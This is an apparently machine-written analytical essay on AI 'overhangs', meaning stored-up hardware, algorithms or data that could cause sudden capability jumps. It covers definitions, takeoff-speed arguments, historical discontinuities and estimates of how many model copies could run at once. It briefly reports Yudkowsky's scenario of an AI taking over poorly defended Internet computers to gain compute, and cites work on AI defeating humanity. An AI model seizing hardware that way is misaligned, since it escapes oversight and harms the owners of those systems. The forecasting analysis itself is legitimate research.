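# Hardware, algorithmic and data overhangs as sources of sudden AI progress

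## What an overhang is, and how the word has been used

In AI forecasting, an overhang is a stock of some input to AI that developers could quickly bring into use but do not yet use to its full effect. The input may be computing hardware, better algorithms or data. If one missing input holds up progress while the others accumulate, its arrival could let developers use the accumulated stock all at once, and capabilities could improve suddenly rather than gradually. Writers have used the word since at least 2008, mostly about hardware, and they have meant several different things by it.

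### Training, running and counting compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input by multiplication and addition to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a prediction of what comes next. During training, the computer works through examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed, and anyone who has them can run the model on new inputs, which is called inference.

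Both activities are arithmetic, so one unit serves for both. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into producing a model, and inference compute is the number that go into running it once it is finished. For language models, which handle text in word fragments called tokens, there is a convenient rule of thumb. Passing one token through the network involves each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, therefore:

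training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it later reads or writes. The training compute would therefore be enough for the finished model to process 30 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. The developer trains the model once but needs the per-token compute every time the model is used.

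Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's best model with a quarter of the FLOP, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method therefore counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute in last year's terms. This conversion assumes that the method saves the same proportion of compute at every size of run. Some methods help large runs far more than small ones, and no single multiplier is right for them.

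Forecasters usually split AI progress into hardware, algorithms and data because the three grow by different processes. More hardware takes factories, electricity and money; better algorithms take research; and more data comes from people's writing, instruments or other programs. Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives an example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Computers solved a benchmark problem in production planning 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware made them roughly 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made them another 43,000 times faster.

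As the entry says, those figures are a clear case of new methods getting more out of existing machines, but they are weaker evidence of an overhang. Spread evenly over fifteen years, a factor of 43,000 is about one doubling a year, and we cannot tell from the two endpoints whether the improvement came in a few jumps or many small steps. Only jumps would suggest that hardware had been underused until a particular idea made better use of it.

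### Room for copies

The word was already in use in the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates to late 2008. They disagreed about whether an AI able to improve itself would quickly outpace everyone else. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his contributions, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or legally rents a great deal of computing power. Its methods are the same, but they now run on thousands of times more hardware. He called this a resource bonanza and compared it with human evolution, in which brain size grew about fivefold over five million years.

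Yudkowsky reserved the word "overhang" for two less obvious resources, processor speed and data. Processors of the time took two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so anyone who worked out how to make chips think might find thought running at the speed of the chip. (The ratio is twenty million to one, but it is a poor guide to how much faster the thinking would be, because a processor step and a neuron's firing are not equal portions of thinking.) He also suggested that people make inefficient use of the experimental results they have already gathered. The idea therefore covered both hardware and data from early on, though later writers mostly took up hardware.

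Three accounts from 2010 to 2014 share a simpler picture of an overhang, in which many AIs can run soon after the first one works. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, describes a hardware overhang as the capacity to run many copies of an AI, or fast or big versions of it, immediately after the first one works. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of copies of an AI filling the available hardware. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, calls the same scenario a "computing overhang": computers keep getting cheaper while the software proves very hard to develop, and when it finally arrives, there is enough cheap computing power for AIs to soon outnumber people.

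The best-known treatment is in the fourth chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher, was asking how quickly a machine of roughly human ability would become one far beyond it. He set the problem out as a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because some of the gains are already available.

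Bostrom's exact wording matters because later writers have stretched it. He describes a hardware overhang as a situation in which, when human-level software arrives, "enough computing power may already be available to run vast numbers of copies" at great speed. The size of the overhang depends on both the program and the world's supply of machines. He noted that a system that starts out on one personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. Bostrom also named content overhang, which is ready-made material, such as the Internet, that becomes useful to a system once it can understand it. A third kind, algorithm overhang, consists of "pre-designed algorithmic enhancements", and he thought it possible but perhaps less likely. "Pre-designed" limits this kind to improvements that somebody has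 already worked out but nobody has yet applied, which excludes undiscovered ideas.

His example of content overhang is the most dated. He imagined a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and that masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks of reaching that level. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading-group discussion of the chapter, asked why such a system would not have already read most of the Internet while learning to read. That was a good question about public text, because developers went on to train language models on enormous quantities of web pages from the start, long before the models could do most of what an adult can. Any content overhang that remains must be in material that developers have not collected, or in what their methods fail to extract from the material they have.

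*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software for them is ready. If somebody turned that hardware over to AI, the world would go almost at once from having one such system to having a great many. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes early, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI stays rare for a while. This is the clearest definition of a hardware overhang, and the one the term should carry when it stands alone.

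### Definitions that come apart

The wiki entry on computing overhang, much of which LessWrong contributors wrote in October 2012, starts with a different definition. It describes a situation in which "new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before", because the earlier algorithms were wasteful. The entry then discusses the possibility of running artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, on a small fraction of the easily available hardware. This later usage is close to AI Impacts' definition, which requires enough hardware to run many systems at once. The opening definition is about algorithms, and could apply even in a world with only one computer.

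By 2023 the term's meaning had drifted enough that Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, recommended that people avoid the phrase or define it each time they use it. (On LessWrong, "tabooing" a word means saying what you mean without it.) He had seen researchers use several definitions, and his friends gave different answers when he asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. He thought this definition was useless because the amount of hardware needed depends on how good the methods are, and arbitrarily good methods would need very little. For forecasting and decisions, he thought the relevant quantities were how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could choose to use, regardless of the global supply. If the term had to have one official meaning, he would use it to measure how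 fast and how far developers could enlarge their biggest training runs.

This is a real change of subject. Bostrom and AI Impacts were writing about running a finished system, and Stein-Perlman's candidate concerns building the next one. The invented model from earlier shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that its developer owns every suitable chip in the world, and that the training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP occupied all of them for 100 days. The chips therefore deliver about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Once training ends they are free to run the model, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and together they can process about 3.5 million tokens per second. If one copy works at ten tokens per second, that is enough for roughly 350,000 copies at the same time. (Real chips tend to lose some of their speed when they generate text, which would lower the number without changing the lesson.)

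If the model counts as powerful AI, this world has a large hardware overhang by AI Impacts' definition, because hundreds of thousands more copies can run on the day the first one works. By Stein-Perlman's definition it has none, because the last training run already used every chip. A run ten times larger would take a thousand days or have to wait for factories to deliver more hardware. The wiki's definition does not apply yet, because nobody has found a new algorithm.

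There can also be an overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense but not in AI Impacts'. Suppose a developer trains a system on one hundredth of the chips it could get, but the system searches through so many possibilities before each answer that running a single copy takes most of the world's hardware. The developer could quickly make the next training run a hundred times larger, so Stein-Perlman's overhang is large. Not enough hardware is left to run a second copy, so AI Impacts' overhang is absent.

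Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post defended some of the older meanings. One argued that the reading he had dismissed raises a useful question, which is how likely it is that one or a few easy-to-find insights would let someone build AGI with far less compute than the largest training runs to date. The commenter admitted that this is inherently fuzzy, since even complete knowledge of every possible design would not tell us how long researchers will take to find the right one. The discussion in that thread also distinguished an overhang before AGI, where the issue is whether a new algorithm could get there before developers have scaled their training runs as far as they can, from an overhang after AGI, where the issue is how much more intelligence a better design could get from the compute used to train the first AGI. Another commenter listed seven things he used the phrase for, including the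 difference between the compute needed to build an advanced system and the compute needed to run one.

People still use the phrase in the dispute over whether slowing AI down would lead to a sudden leap later, often in its old sense. For example, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the case for racing ahead, which it rejects, in terms of how much of the world's hardware the smartest AIs need to run. A reader who has Stein-Perlman's definition in mind could misunderstand the argument without noticing and evaluate a different one.

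### Four stocks to keep apart

Stein-Perlman's advice to name the thing is sound, and following it means saying each time which input is in surplus. Most uses of "overhang" refer to one of four inputs.

One overhang comes from the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. Training a large model takes a huge cluster of chips, and the same cluster can then run many copies of the model, as in the example above. The developer already controls the machines, so nobody has to buy or seize any.

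Unused hardware is a separate category, consisting of chips that stand idle or were built for another purpose. A developer would have to rent, buy or take over these chips before they could run an AI system or help train a larger one. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI spreading over the Internet relies on such hardware, as does Bostrom's scenario of a project that buys thousands of times more computers once its program works. The size of this stock depends on how many of the chips suit AI work and how quickly developers can obtain them.

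Another stock consists of algorithms, both those that researchers have published or tried at small scale but nobody has put to full use, and those that nobody has found. Bostrom meant the unapplied ones, which fit the idea of a stock well enough. Undiscovered algorithms fit it awkwardly, because an idea that will take twenty years of research to find is not ready to use. They belong here only if people would find them quickly once they looked in the right place. Algorithms also change the size of the other stocks. A method that halves the compute needed to run a model doubles the number of copies that the same chips can support.

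The last of the four is untapped data. This includes records that developers cannot get or have not bothered to gather, as well as anything a better learning method could still extract from the data they already have. Bostrom's unread library is an example of the first kind, and Yudkowsky's remark about experimental results concerns the second.

AI companies and business writers tend to use a similar phrase, "capability overhang", for the gap between what existing models can do and what customers use them for. A hospital might pay for a model that could draft its discharge letters but use it only to tidy up e-mails. Closing that gap could change the hospital and the wider economy a good deal, but it would not make the best available system more capable. A borderline case arises when a model fails at a task until an engineer improves its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and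 a working loop. The system as a whole has then gained an ability through a better method, so the gain counts as algorithmic. If customers have not yet adopted the improved system, that is a capability overhang in the commercial sense.

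## When stored-up resources would cause a leap: the argument and its premises

Any of these stocks could lie unused for years and then come into use so gradually that nobody noticed a jump. To predict a leap, one has to claim more than that a stock exists. The full argument has five premises:

1. A stock of some input builds up.
2. Most of it stays unused because another ingredient is missing.
3. The missing ingredient arrives at one stroke.
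4. Developers can then apply the stock quickly.
5. Applying it makes AI far more capable.

There is no leap if any of these premises is false. If developers use every new chip as soon as it is made, they never build up a stock of unused hardware. If the missing algorithm arrives in twenty steps over ten years, the hardware also comes into use over ten years. Extra text does not help a system that has already learned whatever text can teach it.

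The least controversial premise is that the stock grows, at least for hardware, which has been getting cheaper for decades. It is also fairly easy to believe that the stock could be used quickly, since software costs almost nothing to copy and a company with a data centre can choose what to run there. People mostly disagree about why anyone would leave a valuable input unused, and why whatever unlocks it would come suddenly.

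### Hardware-limited and software-limited AI

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, worked out when these conditions would hold for hardware. The "singularity" here is a rapid transition to machines far more intelligent than people. They began with a forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had made in various forms: computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, and so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from cheap computers to working software, because people can have a fast machine without knowing how to program human-level AI on it.

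Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, reviews the evidence on that step. In many fields they found a weak link between better hardware and better AI. Faster machines had greatly improved chess programs, text processing and computer vision, but better software often produced the bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without comparable growth in machine intelligence. They attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research, steps that have to happen one after another. The necessary ideas are rare, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. Ten thousand people working for a year would therefore be unlikely to achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

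They then considered two possibilities. In the first, hardware is the bottleneck, so somebody builds the first human-level AI as soon as computers are barely powerful enough. It runs on nearly the largest computer its makers can afford, which leaves little capacity for a second copy or a faster one. Progress after that is gradual at first because it can go no faster than the hardware supply grows.

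If software is the bottleneck, hardware will pass the level of the human brain and keep improving while researchers are still looking for the right program. Once they find it, the available hardware will far exceed what one human-level AI needs, which is the hardware overhang that Sandberg described. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that the hardware available by then may be enough to run AIs that think much faster than people do. Shulman and Sandberg expected a sharp transition if software was the bottleneck.

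So they concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition to human-level AI that is both late and smooth. If human-level AI arrives long after computers have overtaken the brain, then something other than hardware delayed it. Hardware presumably improved throughout the delay, so a longer delay means a larger hardware surplus. Anyone who expects a late, smooth transition has to explain why that surplus would not cause a leap.

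The leap might not happen for any of three reasons. Hardware might stop improving during the wait. The usual estimates of the brain's computing power might be a poor guide to what AI needs, so hardware could remain the bottleneck for much longer than expected. Or the software could come in useful stages, each of which puts more hardware to work. The last possibility is the most damaging to the argument, which describes software progress as slow and intermittent. Intermittent progress could mean one decisive discovery at the end or thirty moderate ones along the way, and only the first would leave most of the hardware idle until then.

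Sandberg thought the sharp transition was the more dangerous one, since it would give societies little warning and AI developers little time to make their systems safe. He suggested that if it looked likely, people should try to remove the software obstacles earlier, or first develop a hardware-limited alternative such as brain emulation. He admitted that the obstacles would presumably be very hard to remove, since anyone who could easily do so would already have done it.

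### A model with two inputs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the way hardware and algorithms combine. Let H be the amount of hardware and A the quality of the algorithms, both starting at 1. Suppose hardware doubles ten times, so H reaches 1,024, while the algorithms stay the same. Then a single discovery raises A from 1 to 1,024.

Suppose capability equals the smaller of the two numbers, min(A, H). The inputs are then perfect complements, like left and right shoes, so more of one is useless without more of the other. Ten doublings of hardware leave capability at 1, and the discovery then raises it 1,024-fold.

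Now suppose capability equals the square root of A × H. Hardware then helps even with the old algorithms, and its growth alone raises capability from 1 to 32. The discovery raises it by only another factor of 32, to 1,024. The table also includes an intermediate rule, the harmonic mean, under which a shortage of either input limits capability severely but not completely.

| Capability rule | Start (A = 1, H = 1) | After hardware growth (A = 1, H = 1,024) | After the discovery (A = 1,024, H = 1,024) | Size of the jump |
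|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(A, H) | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024-fold |
| 2AH / (A + H) | 1 | about 2 | 1,024 | about 512-fold |
| √(A × H) | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 32-fold |

Under the square-root rule, the 32-fold jump comes from the size of the discovery, not from the stored hardware. If H had stayed at 1, the same discovery would have raised capability from 1 to 32, which is the same proportional gain. Under the minimum rule, the discovery would not raise capability at all if H were still 1, so the jump depends entirely on the hardware that had built up. An overhang therefore adds to a leap only to the extent that the inputs are poor substitutes for each other. They need not be perfect complements. Under the harmonic mean, hardware growth before the discovery raises capability barely twofold, and the jump is still about half as large as under the minimum rule.

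An overhang produces a leap only if the inputs are strong complements and the missing one arrives all at once. If A instead doubles once a year for ten years, with the same minimum rule and 1,024 units of hardware, capability also doubles every year. That is fast progress but not a leap, even though most of the hardware sits idle for most of the decade.

Nobody has measured which rule AI follows, and capability has no natural unit for saying that one system has 32 times as much as another. But the minimum rule is too strict for the fields Shulman and Sandberg looked at, where faster machines did improve existing programs. The assumption that A stays at 1 while H grows a thousandfold is also questionable, because researchers use hardware to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

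### The case against leaving cheap resources unused

Many critics of the overhang argument think developers would never leave such useful resources unused for long. In the 2014 LessWrong reading group, the participant who asked why Bostrom's fast-reading machine had not already read the Internet raised the same question about hardware. If a project needs very little hardware, and more is cheap and helpful, it would be odd for its developers not to be using a lot already. The participant thought these sources of rapid growth would be huge if AI reached human level without having used any of them, but that developers would probably exploit every source of improvement they could find before then.

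In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) developed this into a general case against sudden transitions. He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, so the extremely powerful one would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal.

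Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a leap. He defined it as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Someone who fully accepts Christiano's argument could therefore still expect economic growth several times faster than any in living memory.

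A passage in the essay, which Yudkowsky replied to in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), explains the reasoning in terms of money. If somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform the world. The owner would have had six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to an idle stock. Chips that would turn a mediocre system into a good one are worth buying as soon as the mediocre system exists, and whoever buys them uses up part of the surplus.

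AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* extends the objection to copies. Nearly every product costs more to develop than to reproduce, and software is an extreme example, so the first AGI will not be unusual in being hard to build and easy to copy. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers at once, but this causes no leap in audio players because those computers already have a slightly worse one. Similarly, a new AI system would mostly replace copies of a slightly weaker one. AI Impacts concedes that human-level software would spread quickly if somebody wrote it today and it were far better than anything else those computers could run, but then the software itself would already be a jump.

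This objection assumes that people with money can recognise the value of the stored-up resources. Yudkowsky replied that the slightly worse AI's results may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. If so, hardware that would have helped all along could remain unused for lack of evidence. That could well happen in a neglected field with small budgets. It is less likely once several rich companies have seen that larger training runs work and are competing to pay for them.

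### When a resource becomes usable only past a threshold

A better defence of the overhang argument is that developers may be unable to use the resource until their systems reach a certain level. Some participants in the 2014 reading group suggested that a system below human level might be unable to read, and so unable to use written material, or that the right algorithm might be so different from its predecessors that it does nothing until it suddenly works. In these cases, developers would not have neglected available gains, because they could not have used the resource earlier.

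Yudkowsky's favourite examples have this form. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of their sizes. At 0.999 the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reactor would have about one 22,000th of the neutrons it started with, and the second would have about 22,000 times as many, although the two factors differ by only 0.2 per cent. He expects self-improving AI to behave similarly. In one of his scenarios, researchers assemble the pieces of a working general intelligence and then find that 100 times as many processors give them a brain 100 times as large, so all the unused hardware becomes valuable at that moment.

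He also compares humans with chimpanzees. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet those brains can also design nuclear power plants. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain structures but can do nothing comparable. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make their systems useful and will therefore add generality as early as they can, even if they must sacrifice some speed or money. AI Impacts adds that people may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions rather than to superior individual brains. Human evolution is a single case, and it happened under conditions unlike those in an AI laboratory, so it makes a threshold plausible but gives little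 evidence of how likely one is in AI.

Another kind of threshold comes from needing several skills at once. A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything a driver does before it can drive alone. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, it may be far better than a person at noticing bicycles, and road safety for cyclists could jump when such cars become common. The minimum rule applies here to skills instead of hardware and algorithms. AI Impacts points out that people can often use the strong skills before the weak ones are ready. Drivers have had computer navigation for years, so self-driving cars will not cause a jump in navigation. But some skills are hard to use separately, such as a computer's fast reactions, which are of little use while a person is steering.

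Thresholds answer the objection about cheap resources, but if a system suddenly becomes able to use the stock, the suddenness comes from whatever gave it that ability, not from the size of the stock. A reading-group participant who suggested the threshold saw this problem immediately. AI Impacts reaches a similar view about copying, which may amplify an existing discontinuity but does not seem able to create one. In the two-input model, A has to jump before any amount of H can matter.

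I don't think this makes the overhang irrelevant, though: an amplifier matters a great deal if there is something to amplify.

If an AI system crossed a threshold when there was a thousandfold surplus of hardware, its makers could enlarge it within weeks, whereas with no spare hardware they would have to wait for factories to make more.

People who foresee a threshold will also try to cross it early. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Gunmakers who know this will pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. When they succeed, bullet speed may jump, but value for money hardly changes, because the new gun costs so much more. If developers expect a similar threshold in AI, they will spend heavily to reach it while hardware is still expensive, and will have fewer unused resources when they cross it.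 They will have the most unused resources if the threshold surprises everyone.

### How often technologies have leapt

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) studies how often technologies have made sudden jumps. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

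They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly gain − years since last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention came 95 years early. For exponential trends, the researchers compared the new value with continued exponential growth.

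This yardstick works without a natural unit of capability. If hardware in the two-input model doubles every year, the square-root rule gives a 32-fold gain over ten years, so the further 32-fold jump equals ten years of earlier progress. Under the minimum rule, capability was flat before the discovery, so the earlier rate is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. AI Impacts treats the first step on a previously flat measure as a separate problem.

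The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years, and called those of at least a hundred years large. They found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of the jumps were large. Many came from sparse or erratic records, in which a new point can easily land far from a line drawn through the old ones. Only 14 of the large jumps were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces these to ten events:

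- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables (two events)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures

The transatlantic flight is the closest of these to an overhang. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became much faster over the next sixteen years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, so their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Their flight raised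 the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Yet the airspeed record was fairly smooth. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956. Someone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have foreseen the Atlantic record, and Grace makes the same point about missiles. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane then in service, so crossing speed had to jump once rockets had the range. Both cases support the idea that crossing a threshold can release years of accumulated progress, and give reason to track the inputs as well as the final result.

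The Paris Gun may be another case of unused capacity, though for a different reason. It fired a shell about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building. Its payload was small, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. AI developers are unlikely to leave a powerful input unused for lack of interest.

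Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful. Grace lists several possible reasons: they used a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and the United States spent enormous sums on them. By the time scientists understood that the weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale, and this kind of surprise leaves stored-up resources unused. But nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, which fits the argument about gunmakers.

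Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for other measures. The first Atlantic telegraph cable shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while a ship took more than a week, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. An AI system could likewise make a large jump on one test and a modest one in the work people pay it to do.

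Sudden jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the new ceramic superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Using up a fixed stock should instead produce one jump and then a return to roughly the old rate. Most of these cases therefore look more like the start of a better method than the release of a surplus.

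The collection includes only two AI trends, and neither contains a ten-year jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend, although the researchers had just two earlier years of results to compare it with.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1 per cent per decade. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one during the period studied. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps. But the yearly figure averages over long periods in which very little happened, so it is a poor guide to a field that moves as fast as AI. About 14 per cent of all the progress in these trends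 came in large, clear jumps, and that figure may be more relevant when a lot of progress is likely in a short time.

These figures support starting from a low probability of a century-sized jump on any particular measure of AI, and raising it only for a specific reason, such as an identifiable threshold. They are less informative about smaller jumps that would still be alarming. For example, five years of AI progress in a single week would not count as a discontinuity in this study, because the cut-off is ten years.

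## Costly to train, cheap to run: how many copies of a new system could work at once

The chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. AI Impacts argued that copying amplifies a jump in ability but does not cause one. If that is right, the number of copies indicates how much copying would amplify a jump.

### The arithmetic of a training run

For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, dividing the training compute (6ND) by the inference compute per token (2N) gives the number of tokens that the finished model could process with the compute that went into training it:

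6ND / 2N = 3D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the threefold ratio from the earlier example holds for a model of any size.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a developer used that much compute and followed a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed training budget, 20 training tokens per parameter, then 6 × N × 20N = 5 × 10^26. This makes N about 2 × 10^12 parameters and D about 4 × 10^13 tokens. The same compute could run the trained model for 3D, or about 1.2 × 10^14, tokens. A copy working continuously at 10 tokens per second processes about 320 million tokens in a year, so the training compute could run roughly 390,000 copies for a year.

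That figure measures a total amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the developer uses the compute. If training took 100 days, the same chips working at the same rate could run about 1.4 million copies at once, and those copies would use as much compute in 100 days as training did.

### Why copies grow more slowly than training runs

If the developer keeps to 20 tokens per parameter, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute. A hundredfold larger training run then means a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. Ten times as much text allows ten times as many copies, because their combined output is always 3D, or three times the training text. The rest of the extra compute makes each copy bigger, so it takes more compute to run. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown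 fivefold a year since 2020, which at that ratio would raise the number of copies only about 2.2-fold a year.

Other choices give very different numbers:

| Training run | Parameters | Training tokens | Copies for a year at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^13 | 390,000 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 2 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^14 | 3.9 million |
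| 5 × 10^28 FLOP, no more text than in the first row | 2 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^13 | 390,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the parameters | 5 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.6 million |

In the third row, the developer has run out of text and spends all the extra compute on a larger model, which doesn't increase the number of copies it can run. In the last row, it trains a smaller model for longer. This model is probably somewhat worse than the best one the same compute could have produced, but the developer can run four times as many copies.

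In a sparse model, only some of the parameters are active for each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, therefore counts FLOP per active parameter, and N in both formulas should mean active parameters only. Sparsity reduces the compute needed for training and running by the same proportion, so the 3D rule still holds, but a given set of chips can run more copies. If only a tenth of the 2 × 10^12 parameters in the example were active, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would run about 3.9 million copies for a year instead of 390,000.

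### Published estimates

In the best-known version of this argument, a 2022 blog post titled *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky suggested that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. He was imagining a much larger training run than any of today's. Under the square-root rule, running 300 million copies at 10 tokens per second would require a training run about 600,000 times the size of the one in the example, so his figure doesn't apply to present systems. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 LessWrong post, quotes an estimate closer to the arithmetic above, that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies, each producing ten words a second.

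More recent estimates start from the hardware that companies own or will soon own. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used 44 per cent of them to run models, which gave it about 10^25 FLOP a day for inference. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token took 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. Epoch's median estimate, based on these figures and ChatGPT's message counts, was 19 trillion tokens a day.

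Converting tokens into workers was harder, and Epoch tried two methods. The first assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the daily work of 80 million people. The second used software tasks set by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which gives a workforce of between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch settled on an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model could already do, so it does not mean that GPT-5 could replace 7 million employees.

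The same exchange rate lowers the estimate in the worked example. A copy running at 10 tokens per second produces 36,000 tokens an hour, so it would need about 3 to 28 hours for a task that takes a person one hour. The 390,000 copies would do as much work as 14,000 to 140,000 people working around the clock.

Other forecasts combine many copies with high speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of the next few years, describes a leading company running about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on only 6 per cent of its compute. The scenario assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency first. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human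 speed. He links this claim to the clusters he expects by about 2027.

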